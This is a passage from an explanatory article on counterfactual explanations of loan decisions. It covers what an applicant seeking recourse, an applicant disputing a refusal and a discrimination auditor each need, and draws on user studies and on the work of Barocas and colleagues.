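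The two explanations may also describe different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that make the same predictions on 20 datasets. The models differed on at least one of the top three features in 76.8% of pairs, and in 87.6% of pairs where one model was linear and the other was built from decision trees. In 8% of all pairs, they had none of the top three in common. A bank that replaces its model can therefore make the same decision about the same person for different reasons. Before running the six checks, it helps to confirm that both explanations concern the same version.

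### An applicant who wants the loan

Someone seeking recourse needs changes that she can make and that will work. The bank should explain the decision, leave out features that she can't change, and compare her with similar people it has approved. If she can't raise her income, she needs a clean payment record and either larger savings or a guarantor. The bank should tell her about both options, since only she knows which one is easier.

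Even a correct counterfactual can mislead an applicant. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. If the lender advises an applicant to earn more, she might take a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero and could get her refused again. If she waits for a raise instead, her length of employment also grows, so she needs a smaller raise than the lender suggested. The explanation should therefore also name the facts she has to keep as they are.

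They raise several other problems that the bank has to settle before it writes to her:

- **The scale.** One lender's data may make a year of employment equivalent to $5,000 of income and another's may make it equivalent to $10,000, so the "nearest" change depends on the lender. The effort each change would take her is a better measure, but it varies from person to person.
- **Overshooting.** A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so someone who goes past the target could be worse off.
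- **The terms.** Lenders also set interest rates. The advice that leads to an expensive loan may differ from the advice that leads to a cheap one, and a lender could choose the target that earns it the most.
- **Time.** The bank may retrain its model before she has made the changes. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the bank has to honour it anyway.

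User studies give only mixed support for using counterfactuals to explain decisions to people. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), participants tried to predict an AI system's decisions after seeing either counterfactual or causal explanations. They found counterfactuals more satisfying and trustworthy, but counterfactuals improved their predictions only slightly more than causal explanations did. With either kind, participants became markedly better at predicting from categorical features between training and testing, but did not improve with continuous ones. This matters for loan decisions, where many of the features are amounts of money and therefore continuous.

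*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a study of loan decisions in which people who received counterfactuals understood their explanations less well than people who received feature-based ones (p = 0.015). *EUCA* (2021) describes an experiment by Cai and colleagues with 1,150 people on an online drawing platform. Those who saw examples similar to their own drawing felt they understood the AI better and thought it more capable. Counterfactual examples did not always have this effect, partly because they exposed the AI's limitations.

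These studies measured understanding, satisfaction and predictions, but a refused applicant cares whether she gets the loan next time. Barocas and colleagues call for research on what people do after receiving such explanations, beginning with records of how earlier applicants went from refusal to approval. Until that research is done, a bank can at least test how well people make predictions after reading its letters, as well as how helpful they find them. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) describes a suitable design by Celar and Byrne, in which participants rated the helpfulness of explanations in one task and made predictions in another.

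### An applicant who disputes the decision

Someone contesting a refusal needs to know which facts the bank held against her, including any she can't change. Suppose the missed payment is a clerical error. The nearest counterfactual mentions only her income, so it gives her no reason to check her payment record. She needs both minimal sufficient sets. They show that the missed payment counted against her, but also that the other three facts are enough for a refusal on their own, so she must disprove one of those as well to win.

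In a dispute, the bank should also include features that are hard or impossible to change. Leaving them out makes sense for recourse, but Barocas and colleagues argue that they may be the ones to name here. An explanation that lists only the easiest changes could hide that a decision depended largely on race, and lead the applicant to believe that she could control the outcome.

Principal reasons under American law are closer to what the loan applicant needs, since they are partly meant to show what counted against her. But a lender may write only "length of residence", without saying whether it was too short. A list of four reasons also can't show how the facts combine. "Low income, missed payment, small savings, no guarantor" would be accurate, but she couldn't tell from it that correcting the missed payment alone would not get her the loan.

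### An auditor

An auditor looking for discrimination should let every feature change, including sex and race, and examine many decisions. Lists of top features are a poor basis for such an audit. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared explanations for 200 people in census data for whom a logistic regression and a tree-based model made the same predictions. The models' top three features differed for 99.5% of them. Where sex was in the top three only for the logistic regression, an audit based on these lists would flag it in that model but not in the other.

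A better test is to change only sex in each case and count how many decisions flip, then do the same for pairs of features that include sex, in case sex matters only in combination. The result applies only to that model, so the auditor should repeat the test whenever the bank replaces it. Testing features that stand in for sex also requires a causal diagram.

Banks may object that showing people many counterfactuals, or letting them test changes, would allow outsiders to reconstruct the model. Barocas and colleagues take this risk seriously and expect it to discourage companies from offering such tools to applicants. The objection is weaker for an audit, because an auditor can work under a confidentiality agreement.

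Barocas and colleagues regard disclosure of the method behind an explanation as the absolute minimum, and want the law to require it. For the six checks, the bank would have to record the model version, the output being explained, the reference values, any barred features and costs, the number of minimal flips found, whether the search was exhaustive, and the random seed. This record fits on one page per decision. Without it, an auditor who finds two conflicting explanations may be unable to tell why they differ.
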